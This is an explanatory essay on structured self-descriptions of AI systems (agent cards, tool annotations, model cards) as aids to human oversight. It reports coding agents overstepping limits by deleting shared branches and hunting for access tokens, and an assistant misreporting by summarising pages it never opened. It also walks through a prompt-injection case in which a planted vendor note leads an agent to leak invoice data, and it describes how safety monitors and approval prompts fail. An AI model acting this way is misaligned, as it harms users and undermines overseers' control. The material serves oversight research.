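# Machine-readable self-descriptions of AI capabilities as a tool for human oversight

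## What is a machine-readable self-description of an AI system?

A machine-readable self-description is a structured record, which both people and software can inspect, of what an AI system can do, how well it does it and where it fails. Some are short files that a developer publishes so that other programs can find and call the system. Others contain test results or statements that the system generates about itself. These descriptions are relevant to human oversight because AI systems now carry out long tasks with little human attention, and the people responsible for a system have to decide how far to trust it without watching everything it does.

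Take an invented case. An online marketplace charges its suppliers fees and sometimes charges too much. An AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, reads each supplier's claim, checks it against the invoices and pays the money back. Its record might look like this:

```json
{
  "system": "supplier-refund-agent",
  "configuration": {
    "model": "model-a, version 4",
    "harness": "refund-desk 2.1",
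    "tools": ["read_invoices", "issue_refund"]
  },
  "entries": [
    { "about": "access",
      "claim": "issues refunds without approval",
      "limit_eur": 500,
      "supplied_by": "operator" },
    { "about": "competence",
      "claim": "matches a refund claim to the correct invoice",
      "successes": 188, "trials": 200,
      "conditions": "invoices in English, one currency",
      "supplied_by": "outside tester" },
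    { "about": "propensity",
      "claim": "refers the case to a person when documents conflict",
      "observed": 41, "trials": 50,
      "supplied_by": "outside tester" },
    { "about": "internal process",
      "claim": "compared invoice numbers before amounts",
      "supplied_by": "model" }
  ]
}
```

The format is JSON, a common way of storing data as named fields with values. "Structured" means that each fact is stored under a fixed name. A program that needs the refund limit can read the number 500 from `limit_eur` instead of interpreting a sentence like "the agent handles smaller refunds on its own". "Inspectable" means that people and programs can check and compare the entries. An auditor can see that an outside tester supplied the figure of 188 out of 200 and ask for the trials. A script can compare this month's file with last month's and raise an alarm if the limit has gone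 from 500 to 5,000.

A machine-readable entry can still be false, because software parses a false number as easily as a correct one. The more interesting parts of an entry also tend to be less structured. The `claim` fields above are in ordinary English, and somebody still has to decide what counts as documents that "conflict". Real formats also mix structured fields with free text. For example, an agent card is a JSON file in which an agent's provider lists the agent's identity, skills and interfaces for other software. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that each skill comes with a free-text description.

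### Who supplies an entry, and what it is about

A self-description describes the system it accompanies, but the system need not have written it. In the refund file, the operator wrote the first entry. A record written by a developer or operator is a declared record. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network in which agents look each other up by capability, warns that a match between a request and a declared capability cannot prove that the agent has the capability, or that anyone has authorised it.

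A measured record holds test results or logged outcomes, together with their source and uncertainty. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for verifiable agent identities, includes a sample credential. It is signed and contains the name and version of a benchmark, an overall score of 0.785 out of 1, separate scores for skills such as planning and tool use, a link to the full report and a digital fingerprint of the dataset. A reader who doubts the score can consult the report. However, the sample lacks a margin of error, which a careful measured record would need. An operator who enters "94% accurate" without running any trials has made a declaration, even though it includes a number.

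The last entry in the refund file is a self-report, a statement the model generates about its own abilities, behaviour or internal states. Self-reports take almost no effort to produce and can cover matters that nobody has tested, including the claim the agent is now handling. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are reliably connected to what happened inside the model.

Confusion about what an entry describes does more damage than confusion about who wrote it, because readers can easily take a true entry about one subject as reassurance about another.

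Access is what the system is connected to and what it is permitted to do. For example, the refund agent can pay out up to €500 without approval. An agent can have this permission and still pay the wrong supplier half the time, so a statement of access does not show how reliable the system is.

Competence is how often the system succeeds at a given kind of task under stated conditions. The refund agent matched 188 of 200 claims (94 per cent) to the right invoice when all the invoices were in English and in one currency. An overseer can't tell from this figure how well the agent handles Polish invoices, or what it does when a supplier's claim contradicts the invoice, since it might detect every contradiction and still pay.

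An agent's propensity is what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. The agent referred 41 of 50 conflicting cases to a person. How much the other nine matter again depends on its access. If the agent could only read invoices and draft recommendations, those cases would cost nothing until a person acted on a recommendation. If it could issue refunds of up to €500 each, they could cost up to €4,500.

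The entry on internal process concerns how the system reached its result. Even if the model really did compare invoice numbers before amounts, it may have picked the wrong invoice. A correct match could also have come from another procedure that happens to work on these invoices but will fail on next year's.

The subjects are partly connected. Without the `issue_refund` tool, the agent could not pay anybody, however skilled the model, so a missing permission rules out some actions. But having a tool doesn't show that the system uses it well.

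A description also differs from a rule, though the same line of text can be either. "Limit: €500" may report how the operator has set up the payment software, or it may be an instruction that something else has to enforce. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a separate machine-readable file for rules, in which every entry has one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. On this account, a policy card prescribes what a system must do, while model cards and similar documents describe the system. Mavračić adds that two agents built on the same model will behave differently under different policy cards, which raises the question of what exactly a record describes.

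### The model and the deployed system

A model is the trained network. A deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data, permissions and safeguards. People often say "model" when they mean the system, as in "the new model can search the web". This is a mistake when describing access, because the tools and permissions belong to the system.

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) documented users asking an assistant for things it could not do. They studied logs from a free public chat service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The service had no web access, could not run code and kept no memory between sessions. The researchers used language models to pick out candidates from 11,429 conversations that contained Python code, then reviewed 754 by hand.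 In 450 of these, the user's request assumed an ability the assistant lacked. The most common assumption, in 221 conversations, was that the assistant could read a web page or some other live resource.

The assistant did not reliably report its own limits. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found an explicit refusal in only 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7 per cent. That count is a lower bound, since the search missed softer admissions. In other conversations the assistant summarised pages it had never opened, and in one case it confirmed a reminder it had no way to set.

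These are old models, and newer ones may well refuse more often, but the cause of the confusion remains. The operators could have connected the same models to a search tool, and users could not reliably tell from the conversation whether they had done so. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a standardised "specs sheet" in the interface, and think that listing the commonly expected features that are absent may matter more than listing those that are present. The refund record would benefit from such a line, for example "The agent cannot see bank statements."

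An AI system's competence also depends on its configuration. In September 2026 Anthropic released one set of model weights in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 technical tasks at a computer's command line, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 55.8 per cent for Fable and 60.9 per cent for Mythos. The gap is only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. Tools made a similar difference on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very hard questions. Fable 5.1 answered 60.9 per cent correctly by reasoning alone and 65.0 per cent with web search and code execution. Each section of the card sensibly identifies the configuration that Anthropic tested. This practice matters for later releases too, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos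 5.2* (2026) again describes two products with "the same underlying model".

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that assembles its input, passes on its tool calls and decides when to retry or stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often affects performance more than the choice among models of comparable strength. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, in a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. The scores of six leading models in the standardised harness differed by at most 4.9 points.

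Most such comparisons run each combination only once, although scores vary when the same model repeats the same test in the same harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of changing the harness with this variation. They tested seven models in three harnesses on coding tasks and reran many combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. Where they had enough tasks to bound the difference between two harnesses, the bound was 2 to 5 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the harness had little effect on success. Across three models, three harnesses and 642 tasks, the harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, compared with 2.7 per cent for the model. The harness did affect token use, with one model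 using twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per solved task in one harness as in another.

For coding, then, the claim that the harness usually matters more than the model looks too strong. But averages are not much help to someone writing a record for one system, and Liu and Han also found exceptions among specific pairings of harness and model. With one model, the harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With another model, it led one of them by 14 points.

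Other kinds of work may be more sensitive. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.852 on one benchmark to 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark, though the lower figure has a very wide margin of error. The closest evidence for the refund agent comes from a small retail customer service test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. Scores also varied by about two tasks between single runs by chance.

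Nobody can tell in advance whether a given pairing is one of the exceptions, so a record has to identify the configuration behind each result. Liu and Han's definition of a configuration is worth adopting: one model, in one harness, on one task set, with one fixed group of settings. Under that definition, the refund agent's result of 188 out of 200 belongs to version 4 of the model in version 2.1 of the refund software, with two tools, on English invoices. If the operator updates the software, the figure may still hold, but it becomes a prediction about the new system. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) proposes that the record include a declaration listing, for each configuration an agent is meant to run in, which properties there is evidence for and how strong that evidence is. It does not specify the format or the grades of evidence.

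### Oversight, and the origin of the idea

Human oversight of a system like the refund agent consists of deciding where to deploy it, which of its actions to approve in advance, what to watch while it runs and when to stop it. The marketplace might restrict the agent to suppliers who invoice in English, require a signature for amounts above €500, have a clerk read a sample of the conflicting cases, and switch the agent off if it makes more than a set number of wrong payments in a week. Oversight in this sense is the work of the people responsible for the system, and a supplier's right to contest a refused refund is a related but separate matter.

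These records descend from documents written for human readers. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a card of one or two pages to tell users what the system "can and cannot do". The proposal drew on the electronics industry, where components come with datasheets on their performance under different test conditions. A card has nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, and results broken down by group. The breakdown can show that a face-analysis model works badly for some skin types even if its average result is good.

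Prose of this kind is hard to search, compare across systems or update automatically. For this reason, *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) presents each card in two parallel versions, a visual summary for people and a machine-readable file that software can query. A regulator could query the file to check, for example, whether the provider has recorded any measure against discrimination. Amith and colleagues had already published a formal vocabulary for machine-readable model cards in 2022. Those cards describe a model, whereas an AI Card describes a particular use of a whole system, including its components, its risks and the control that people have over its outputs. There is little evidence that AI Cards help. In a first survey, 23 master's students judged the format broadly useful and gave it a usability score of 66.3 out of 100, but the survey did not test whether the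 cards help anyone supervise an AI system better.

An overseer still needs to know how much a fully accurate record would improve decisions about deploying, approving, monitoring and stopping a system. They also need to know the accuracy of the entries that developers, testers and the models themselves supply.

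## What could an accurate record tell an overseer, and what would it leave out?

Suppose every entry in the refund agent's file is true. The marketplace could use the file when choosing the agent, setting its permissions, directing monitoring, investigating a failure and deciding which payments a person should approve. For approvals, it could also estimate how much money a true entry saves.

### Decisions that a true record could improve

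Much oversight happens before an agent runs. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. The developers set limits in advance and planned tasks with the agent, and they also watched agents live and reviewed finished work.

A buyer choosing a system would compare the test conditions in the file with its own workload. The refund agent's 94 per cent comes from English invoices in one currency, so a marketplace that receives a third of its invoices in Polish has evidence about only two-thirds of its work. The buyer may also care whether the agent gets every case in a series right. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that an agent with success rate p gets k cases in a row right with probability p^k if its errors are independent. At a 94 per cent success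 rate, the agent has only a 54 per cent chance of correctly matching all of a supplier's ten claims. If the errors cluster around certain suppliers, most suppliers will do better than this and a few will do much worse.

Zhu and Cai recommend that operators expand an agent's permissions only where evidence supports it, including evidence that somebody would detect a failure and could recover from it. The refund file has figures for matching invoices and referring conflicts but none for changing a supplier's bank details, so an operator who followed this advice would withhold that permission until somebody had tested the agent on that task.

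The file supplies an expected error rate for monitoring. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they look at aggregate behaviour and redesign or retrain the system. The file probably helps more with systemic oversight. At 94 per cent accuracy, an auditor who samples 100 claims should find about six mismatches, and finding 12 would be a reason to look for a cause. The file also records that the agent failed to refer nine of 50 conflicting cases, so a clerk should sample conflicting cases more heavily than routine ones.

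After a failure, investigators can use the record to narrow down the possible causes. If €900 went to the wrong supplier although the record gives a limit of €500, somebody changed the setting, the agent made two payments, or another system paid. Investigators would need the payment log to find out which. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, caution that log audits work only if the procedure can identify what happened. They also argue that overseers need to understand a system's inputs, outputs and components and how these interact, and an accurate record could supply some of that knowledge.

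### When does human review pay?

Approval is the decision that comes up most often. Let p be the agent's success rate on a kind of case, L the loss from an error, d the chance that a reviewer catches an error, and c the cost of reviewing one case. Review prevents a loss only when the agent makes an error and the reviewer catches it, so its expected benefit per case is (1 − p) × L × d. A person should therefore review when

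(1 − p) × L × d > c.

Suppose an error by the refund agent costs €400, the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors, and a review costs €6 of a clerk's time. Review then saves money when the error rate exceeds 6 ÷ (400 × 0.8), or 1.875 per cent, which means p is below about 98.1 per cent. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same rule for a perfect reviewer, with a threshold of one minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. Here that would be 98.5 per cent.

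The refund agent's file lists its accuracy as 94 per cent, which is low enough that every claim needs review. If the file listed 99 per cent, the marketplace would skip review, and it would save money if that figure were true. But if the true accuracy were 95 per cent, the agent would make 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the marketplace would lose €20,000. With review, the marketplace would have paid its clerks €6,000 and lost €4,000 on the ten errors they missed.

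| True success rate | Cost of 1,000 cases without review | Cost of 1,000 cases with review |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | €4,000 | €6,800 |
| 95% | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| 94% | €24,000 | €10,800 |

With these numbers, overestimating the AI's capability costs more than underestimating it. Believing 99 per cent when the true figure is 95 wastes €10,000 per 1,000 cases, compared with €2,800 for the reverse error.

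Under the rule, how competent an agent must be to work without review also depends on its permissions. If the marketplace cut the agent's limit to €100 and sent larger claims to a clerk, an error could cost at most €100. Reviewing these small claims would save money only if p were below 92.5 per cent, so an agent that is right 94 per cent of the time could handle them alone.

A more detailed record is even more useful. The 188 successes in 200 trials might consist of 178 successes in 180 routine cases and ten in 20 unusual ones. Review would then save an average of €3.56 per routine case, less than the clerk's €6, and €160 per unusual case. The marketplace would save more overall by reviewing only the unusual cases, a tenth of its claims, than by reviewing them all.

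A case-by-case calculation misses some effects of reviews and errors. A clerk who spends longer on one claim delays the others in the queue, so *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost to reviewer time, which raises the error risk at which review becomes worthwhile. Errors can also spread. A wrong refund might alter the ledger that the agent consults for its next decision. Under the simple rule, either all or none of the cases in a group of similar cases are reviewed, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that this changes once unreviewed errors make later errors more harmful. In one of its examples, the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost. No actions would be reviewed under the simple rule, but about a fifth would be under the model with spreading errors.

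### What a true record leaves out

The calculation assumes that each case has a risk somebody could have measured beforehand. But some risks arise only when an agent combines tools that are harmless separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that AI applications use to find and call tools. Its tool annotations label a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. The protocol's maintainers write that a tool such as `search_emails` "isn't safe or dangerous on its own", because the risk depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

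The developer Simon Willison explains that data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. If the marketplace gave the refund agent `search_emails`, the agent would have access to both private messages and text written by strangers. If the marketplace then added a tool for sending messages, a stranger's email could instruct the agent to forward the marketplace's contracts, even if the label on every tool were accurate.

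Unlike a label on one tool, a record of the whole system can list all the tools, so software can raise a warning when the dangerous combination is present. But an office assistant that reads and answers email has all of these abilities by design, so the warning would always be on. The risk then depends on what the agent does with those abilities on a given day.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the refund agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the message would contain data the user ruled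 out. No record written in advance could show that report.csv contains raw invoice rows, because the agent copied them there during the task. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files derive from which data. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violating steps, and when they let it block actions, harmful effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent.

A record also describes an AI's performance only in the situations where the results were collected. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts Anthropic's attempts to have its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the second attempt, with better models and oversight tools, performance improved substantially in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An accurate record of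 the results in Anthropic's offices would have given the newspaper little warning. Zhu and Cai make a similar point about test websites, which researchers can reset after a mistake. Success there does not show that an agent is safe with live accounts, where cancelling a booking or sending a message affects other people.

A true result can also go out of date quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of its automated safety check for coding agents with OpenAI's, using versions current in mid-July. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before publication, which could change the results. Even when the refund agent itself isn't updated, its success rate could fall because a large supplier redesigned its invoices.

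Competence entries also leave out what the agent will choose to do with its abilities. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents with the company's own coding agent. Asked to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code), an agent found the ones on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another agent hit a login error and, without asking permission, began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have been issued for a different task. Neither agent failed for lack of skill, and a more competent one might have found a token sooner. A record can include propensity entries, such as the refund agent's 41 referrals in 50 conflicting cases. But each entry covers a choice that a tester thought to set up, and few testers would think of every shortcut available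 to a resourceful agent.

Finally, a record of what an agent does on average cannot explain a particular action. If the refund agent paid the wrong supplier, an investigator could learn from the 94 per cent figure only that such errors happen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that simple-sounding questions, such as why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan, can be "effectively unanswerable in practice". The agent may offer a reason, but that reason can differ from what caused the action.

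### Can people use the information at an agent's speed?

Mitchell and colleagues argue mainly that people struggle to oversee agents, which produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than people can review them. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, people also lose the skills needed to spot mistakes because the agent does the work that used to exercise those skills, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which developers may reward confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking if they train agents on approvals from tired users.

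The evidence for approval fatigue is strong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time. They caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

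Anthropic was making the case for replacing such requests with software, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so people protecting their own files might do better. Still, the result is far below the invented catch rate of 80 per cent in the review rule. With d at 0.136 and the other numbers unchanged, reviewing the refund agent's work would pay only if the agent's success rate were below 89 per cent. At 94 per cent, the clerk would cost the marketplace €2.74 more per claim than the review saved. With d at 0.05, the threshold would drop to 70 per cent. An overseer with an accurate p can therefore still make the wrong decision if d is wrong.

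d also depends on how much the overseer sends to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 cases, sending all 125 test actions to review let through 57 per cent of the dangerous ones, while sending only 64 per cent of the actions let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, so the exact optimum means little, but the decline Anthropic measured within sessions suggests that real reviewers have a broadly similar curve.

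Many users stop reviewing requests because of the burden. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful reader could have approved it.

Better information helps people reject harmful requests, but it also slows them down and leads them to reject more legitimate ones. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 people to make 960 approval decisions, half of them on harmful requests. With a plain prompt, participants approved 55 per cent of the harmful requests. With a display that quoted the user's original instruction and linked the earlier steps to their consequence, they approved 24.2 per cent. The display also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and the share of legitimate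 requests rejected from 8.3 to 14.2 per cent. The review rule does not account for these extra rejections. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts at all. A chronological log with the same facts reduced harmful approvals to 32.5 per cent, and the difference between the log and the display could be due to chance.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned how an agent's steps and assumptions appear on screen. The 12 participants in their final study found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

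*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found overconfidence in code review. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. When the defect passed the automatic checks, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, even though the instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions. When a check visibly failed, they readily identified the problem. Their alertness after a failure seems to have worn off quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these last groups are small.

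None of these experiments gave people a self-description of the agent, so they don't directly show how much one would help. But a clerk would have to read it in the same few seconds they have to read everything else. The programming study suggests that a warning at the right moment ("this invoice is in a language nobody has tested") would help more than a complete file the clerk had read earlier in the week.

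There is also some evidence that oversight is changing form instead of disappearing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval fatigue as a weakness of current controls, but it also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically and interrupt their agents more often. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of single permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it presents. People appear more willing to exercise judgement on a whole plan than on its individual steps.

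### Letting software filter the cases

When people cannot read every record, software can read the structured fields and pass on only the cases that need a person. This is the best answer to the problem of limited attention, and it is a reason to make records machine-readable. Given 200 claims, a program can apply the review rule to each one, send the 20 unusual cases to a clerk and let the other 180 through.

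Claude Code's auto mode shows how such a filter can work in layers. The software allows a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those that search or read files. It also allows edits inside the user's project, where people can inspect and undo them. A language model checks the remaining actions, first with a quick yes-or-no test and then, if that test flags an action, with more careful reasoning. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in a person. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to persuade the model to approve an action.

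The results favour the filter over tired human reviewers. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in testers' sessions, and its performance did not decline as the sessions went on. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It did worse on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17 per cent of 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

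If software caught 83 per cent of the refund agent's errors, about 1 per cent of all claims would still go wrong, and having a clerk review everything the software passed would no longer be worth the cost. Anthropic tested the software on a different kind of mistake, so whether it could catch that share of mismatched invoices is unknown.

Filters that rely on descriptions of tools have done less well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four consequences: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data. The rules cut the average number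 of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who set them blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent for those who reviewed every action.

The filter caused little of this. Participants chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, so most excessive actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of those. People who saw every action approved only 40 per cent. It is unclear why people who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share, and Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison needs some caution. But it counts against the hope that people will automatically look harder at each case when there are fewer of them.

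Yan assigned the actions in that experiment to categories by hand. In a separate test, a language model sorted real tools by their consequences, using their names, descriptions and input formats. If a rule had forbidden one kind of action, the model's sorting would have let through 14 per cent of the tools the rule should have blocked. Yan concludes that this sorting is too unreliable to serve as a security boundary on its own.

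Mitchell and colleagues think better tools would help. Their proposals include limits on what an agent may do without approval, automatic checks of properties that can be assessed without judgement, and review of related actions in one batch. But they doubt that tools are enough, because no interface can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who no longer knows the work. They therefore also recommend breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that test whether reviewers are still paying attention. The planted errors would also give the marketplace a measured value for d.

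Filtering also makes a false entry more dangerous. A clerk who sees every claim may notice that more of them are wrong than the file indicates, but a program that reads a figure of 99 per cent in the file will skip the whole group. If the true figure is 95 per cent, that costs €10,000 per 1,000 claims. The marketplace should therefore have a person check a small random sample of the claims the filter lets through.

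## What do today's formats for tools, agents and models record?

A program can filter the refund agent's cases only if the record has the fields the program needs. None of the main formats in use or under discussion in 2026 has a standard place for all four entries in the refund file. A good test of any format is whether it has standard fields for two of them, the €500 limit, which describes access, and the 188 successes in 200 trials, which describe competence.

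### Agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets agents from different companies hand each other work. Google launched it in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts it and dates the first stable version, 1.0, to March 2026. Every agent that follows the protocol must have an agent card.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields. Eight are compulsory: the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where other software can reach it, the optional protocol features it supports, its default input formats, its default output formats, and its skills. The provider may add its own name, the login methods and requirements, a link to documentation, an icon and digital signatures. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and keywords, and can also have example requests and its own formats and login requirements. The refund agent's skill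 might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "supplier-refunds",
  "name": "Supplier refunds",
  "description": "Checks refund claims against invoices and pays valid claims up to EUR 500.",
  "tags": ["refunds", "invoices", "payments"],
  "examples": ["Supplier 114 paid the March fee twice. Please refund one."]
}
```

The €500 limit fits only in the free-text description, and there is no field for the 188 successes in 200 trials. An operator could put them in an extension, a block of custom fields, but other companies' software would have to be programmed to read it.

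The protocol defines a skill as something the agent is "likely to succeed at". Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a trimmed version of the card, uses "highly likely to succeed at". Neither version gives a threshold, so two agents that succeed 70 per cent and 99 per cent of the time could list the same skill in the same words. A marketplace following the review rule would treat those two agents very differently.

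The card also has a `capabilities` field, but it covers technical features such as whether the agent can stream its answer as it works. It is easier to hold a provider to these entries than to the skills it lists. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), an agent that doesn't declare support for push notifications must return a specific error when a client asks for them. A client can check that with one request, whereas checking a skill would take many trials and an agreed standard of success.

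The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a client find an agent's card by fetching it from a fixed path on the agent's domain (`/.well-known/agent-card.json`), searching a registry, or using a preconfigured address. The client then uses the first address listed on the card whose communication method it supports. After logging in, it may receive an extended card that lists more skills. An overseer who reads only the public card could therefore miss skills that the agent offers to logged-in clients.

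Clients also use the card to decide whether an agent suits a task, according to A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*. Ghumare notes that agents that route work to other agents read the card's skills for this purpose, and calls the example requests "closer to product copy than to documentation". Because the card affects which agent is chosen, providers have a reason to describe their agents' skills generously.

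The card leaves out the agent's own access too. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a client doesn't see its tools, memory or model. The login fields record what a customer needs in order to use the refund agent, but not which bank accounts the refund agent can use. The version number applies to the whole agent, and no field identifies the model or harness behind it. If the provider replaced the model without changing the version number, a reader could not tell from the card.

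### Tool annotations and the value of a hint

An agent's tools often come with labels of their own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had tool annotations since March 2025. Apart from a display title, an annotation consists of four optional hints, each either true or false:

- `readOnlyHint`: whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint`: whether its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it. The default is true.
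- `idempotentHint`: whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: whether the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites. The default is true.

A client should therefore treat a tool without annotations as if it could do harm. As a result, a harmless search tool whose developer left out the hints will trigger needless approval requests and add to approval fatigue. Many servers (the programs that supply tools) omit the hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

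Four true-or-false values can express little about the refund agent's `issue_refund` tool. The tool isn't read-only, and it isn't safe to repeat, because a client that tries again after a dropped connection could pay the supplier twice. The destructive hint is harder to set, because a refund adds a payment to the ledger and deletes nothing. A developer could reasonably choose false, and a client that warned only about destructive tools would then show no warning before money left the account. None of the hints can record the €500 limit.

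The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The protocol's designers disagreed about how useful annotations were under that rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. They settled on calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

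The defaults support Hosmer's view. Since a client already assumes the worst, a hint changes its behaviour only by marking the tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat or closed to the outside. A client shouldn't accept these reassurances from an untrusted server. If it applies the defaults, it can also ignore that server's warnings, which only repeat them. The maintainers make an exception for the title, on the grounds that the worst outcome is a bad display name. But a clerk who saw the title "Check invoice" above a request to make a payment might well approve the payment.

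Hints from a trusted server are more useful. A company that runs its own servers can let software approve read-only tools and ask a person about destructive ones. It can also combine hints with other information, for example by blocking tools that contact external systems once an agent has read private data. However, most clients trust any server the user has installed. In March 2026 the maintainers knew of no client that showed annotations in its approval requests. The nearest equivalent in wide use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 per cent of users had switched on.

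The maintainers distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces a rule. A hint should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. A contract belongs in the software that controls permissions or runs the tool, because that software can enforce it. An overseer who needs a guarantee needs a contract. If a €500 refund limit were a hint, a client could use it to decide when to ask a clerk. If it were a contract, the payment software would reject a refund of €501, regardless of what the agent claimed or how its tool was labelled.

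By March 2026 developers had made five proposals for new annotations or related features in the Model Context Protocol. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one, on trust and sensitive data, after running into gaps in their own products. For each proposal, the protocol's maintainers ask what a client would do differently because of it, and whether the information would be useful if the client didn't trust whoever supplied it. A success rate would do well on the first question, because a client could use it to decide whether a person should review a case. But a developer who wants people to use a tool has a reason to overstate the rate, so it would do badly on the second. The group responsible for annotations was still discussing proposals in July.

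### Bills of materials and AI Cards

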